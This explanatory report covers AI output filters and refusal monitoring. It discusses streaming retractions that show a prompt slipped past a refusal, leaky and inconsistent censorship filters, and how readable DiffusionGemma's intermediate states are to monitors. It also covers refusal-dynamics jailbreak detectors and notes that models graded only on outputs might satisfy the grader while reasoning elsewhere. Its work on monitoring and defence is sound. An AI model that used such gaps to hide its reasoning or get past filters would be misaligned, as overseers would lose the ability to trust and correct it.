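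Anthropic's classifiers can interrupt an answer while it is streaming. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains how a developer's program can recognise such a stop, but the program may already have received the earlier text by then. Anthropic tells developers to clear the conversation before continuing, because the model will otherwise keep refusing. Anthropic charges customers for output up to the refusal, and Microsoft charges for tokens generated before its filter acts, even in the mode that checks text before releasing it.

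### Text that disappears from the screen

404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* reported that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot sometimes showed users an answer and then abruptly deleted it. Windows Report reproduced the behaviour on Windows 11 in *Another Copilot bug reported, it retracts responses to inappropriate questions*. Copilot refused openly offensive questions immediately, so the retractions affected requests that looked acceptable until the answer was under way. A visible retraction shows an attacker that the prompt got past the model's own refusal, even if the attacker doesn't save the text.

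Text can also reach a user's computer without appearing on the screen. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines filters that enforce state censorship, but the technical problem is the same. According to a summary by Lantern, an anti-censorship project, all five services tested sent some or all of a blocked answer to the user's machine. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer, but the browser displayed only a word or two.

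The output filters were also inconsistent. Lantern reports that, of 349 queries that triggered output blocking, only 29 did so in all five attempts. Blocks on the queries themselves were almost perfectly consistent. An output filter checks different wording each time, so a user who asks again may get an answer that the service withheld before.

### What a monitor gains from keeping drafts

When a model resets and then refuses, the final text looks the same whether the discarded draft was a set of instructions or another refusal. A monitor that saves the draft can tell the two cases apart. Over many requests, drafts could reveal a user who keeps getting the model to start harmful answers, even if every final answer is safe.

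The reset itself is a useful warning because Zhang and colleagues' models seldom reset on requests unrelated to safety. But many resets are unnecessary, so a reset is more reliable evidence of a harmful request than of a harmful draft.

A provider that keeps drafts builds up a store of material it decided not to release, and anyone who gains access to that store can read it. Reset tokens and pipelines add at most a few drafts per answer. A diffusion model produces a new version of its text at every step, and part of what it carries forward to the next step is not text.

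### Can people read DiffusionGemma's intermediate states?

People can read most of what DiffusionGemma passes from one step to the next, according to a June 2026 audit by Engels and colleagues. The audit uses opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) introduced in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without passing through something a person can interpret. An autoregressive model has to produce a readable token before it can start on the next, which keeps this depth low. DiffusionGemma can take up to 48 steps before it finishes a canvas.

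The upper bound on this depth is 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model. For DiffusionGemma, it is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if nothing between its steps is readable. If everything between the steps is readable, the chain restarts at each step and the bound falls to 23,571 (1.1 times Gemma 4's). DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the 608,016 bound is about three times too high for ordinary use.

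So the result depends on what passes between steps. One part is the canvas, which consists of ordinary tokens. The other is the self-conditioning record, a list of numbers for each position. For position $i$ it is

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ there, and $e_v$ is the list of numbers that represents that token inside the model. The record is therefore a weighted mixture of words, which makes it easier to translate back into text than an arbitrary internal state.

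Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping only the tokens in the record with a probability above 3% and flattening the rest. The model did as well as before on maths, science and coding benchmarks. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the kept tokens matched or resembled a word in the finished text at most ten positions away. The others could be harmless alternatives or could carry reasoning that nobody has decoded, and Engels and colleagues say their argument "is not airtight".

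In a later informal follow-up, researchers looked for hidden reasoning in the record. With a slower, gentler decoding schedule, DiffusionGemma could work well with only the single most likely token at each position, but the record did matter in a few cases. When they asked for a sentence whose words form a palindrome, the canvas first showed a phrase about falling leaves and then switched to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability before it appeared, and removing that probability could prevent the switch. The researchers did not test refusals, but a harmful answer might gain probability in the same way before replacing a refusal, which would give some warning to a monitor that tracked second choices.

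Opaque serial depth measures how much unreadable reasoning a design allows, though a model may do less. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) found that the measure overestimates the concern for some other designs, including DeepSeek's. These overestimates were small compared with the increase from removing the readable text between steps, so the measure can still detect the most worrying changes. The paper suggests weighting each chain by the amount of computation it contains.

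### Readable states, unclear reasoning

In tests by Engels and colleagues, monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. The monitor read each model's chain of thought and answer, then tried to infer facts about the model's behaviour. In some tests, the researchers changed the prompt in a way that affected the answer, and the monitor had to infer what had changed in the reasoning. In others, the problem could be solved only in certain ways, and the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used one of them.

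The comparison has two weaknesses. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor, so the results may understate how readable its reasoning is. They may also overstate it, because the answers ran over many canvases, which the model writes in order, much as an autoregressive model writes tokens. Its reasoning within one canvas could be harder to monitor, and the tests did not measure that separately.

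In their summary of the audit, Engels and colleagues warn that someone can read each intermediate state without understanding how the model reached its answer. Any position can influence any other, so words at the end of a canvas may have determined words at the beginning. They conclude that DiffusionGemma's method is harder to follow than that of a comparable autoregressive model.

In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In the series 5, 8, 13, 21, for instance, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need the 13 to calculate 21. DiffusionGemma often solved the task by writing the 3, working out the later numbers, and only then replacing the 3 with "Gold". The final text therefore omits a digit that the answer depended on, and a monitor would have to read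 the intermediate steps to see it.

Reading all the intermediate predictions takes a lot of work. A canvas has 256 positions, so 16 steps produce 4,096 top predictions and 48 steps produce 12,288, not counting second choices. Engels and colleagues did not build a monitor for everyday use, and they list as an open question whether intermediate predictions would improve monitoring.

### Refusals that recover only internally

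A monitor can also read the model's internal state directly, which may reveal more than any draft. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi and colleagues do this with a signal called Step-Wise Refusal Internal Dynamics (SRI), which tracks how closely the internal state matches refusal at each step of generation. In some harmful answers, this state moves only part of the way back to refusal, which they call incomplete internal recovery. No refusal appears in the text of these answers, so a monitor that kept every draft would still miss the partial recovery.

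Rahimi and colleagues' detector, SRI Guard, uses the signal to identify jailbreaks as the model writes, and it works with both autoregressive and diffusion models. They report that it also detects kinds of attack that were not used to build it, with accuracy close to that of the best existing detectors. It adds less than 1% as much computation as existing defences do, presumably because the model has already produced the internal states the detector needs.

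Other work supports the idea that a suppressed refusal leaves traces. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that in autoregressive models, an internal pattern associated with refusal often persists even when the GCG attack has suppressed the signal at the end of the process. For diffusion models, Liu, Chen and colleagues' *D²-Monitor* looks for signs of hesitation across the denoising steps to identify cases that a low-compute detector is likely to misjudge.

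The detector in *Beyond the Prompt* acts before the model writes anything, so there is no text to withdraw. It combines the model's internal state at the prompt with its state at the empty answer positions. This lowered average attack success from 63.29% to 3.31%, compared with 11.27% for a detector that used the prompt alone. It caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary benchmark tasks, though such tasks seldom sound dangerous.

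### Does grading only the final answer make drafts less safe?

There is a plausible argument that it does, but no direct experiment. Suppose training gives a model +1 for a safe final answer and −1 for a harmful one, whatever the draft contained. If drafts are harmful with probability $p$, the model repairs a share $r$ of them, and safe drafts stay safe, the average reward is

$$1 - 2p(1-r)$$

As a model gets better at taking back harmful drafts, it gains less of this reward by not writing them. Reducing $p$ by a small amount raises the reward by $2(1-r)$ times that amount. This factor is 2 with no repairs and falls to 0.12 when $r$ is 94%, the rough figure for Sel and colleagues' RLBF model.

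The small improvement in RLBF's first attempts fits this argument, but that experiment was not designed to test the effect of grading. A direct test would train two copies of one model, penalise harmful drafts in only one, and compare their drafts using a judge not used in training.

A penalty of $c$ for each harmful draft would raise the factor to $2(1-r)+c$, so even a small penalty could matter. Cao and colleagues rewarded safe outlines as well as safe answers, and their model's outlines became almost entirely safe. But a model trained this way may learn to write drafts that satisfy the grader while it does its real reasoning elsewhere. Engels and colleagues note that training pressure on a chain of thought could make it less informative. They also suggest that heavy training on outcomes alone might make a diffusion model's internal states harder to read, so drafts may become less useful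 to a monitor even if they are left ungraded.

Whether to penalize a model for a bad draft it withdraws probably depends on who can see the draft. The case for a penalty is strong if users may receive the draft before the model withdraws it, because the harm is then real. If only a monitor can read it, an honest record of the bad draft may be more useful than a clean-looking one.
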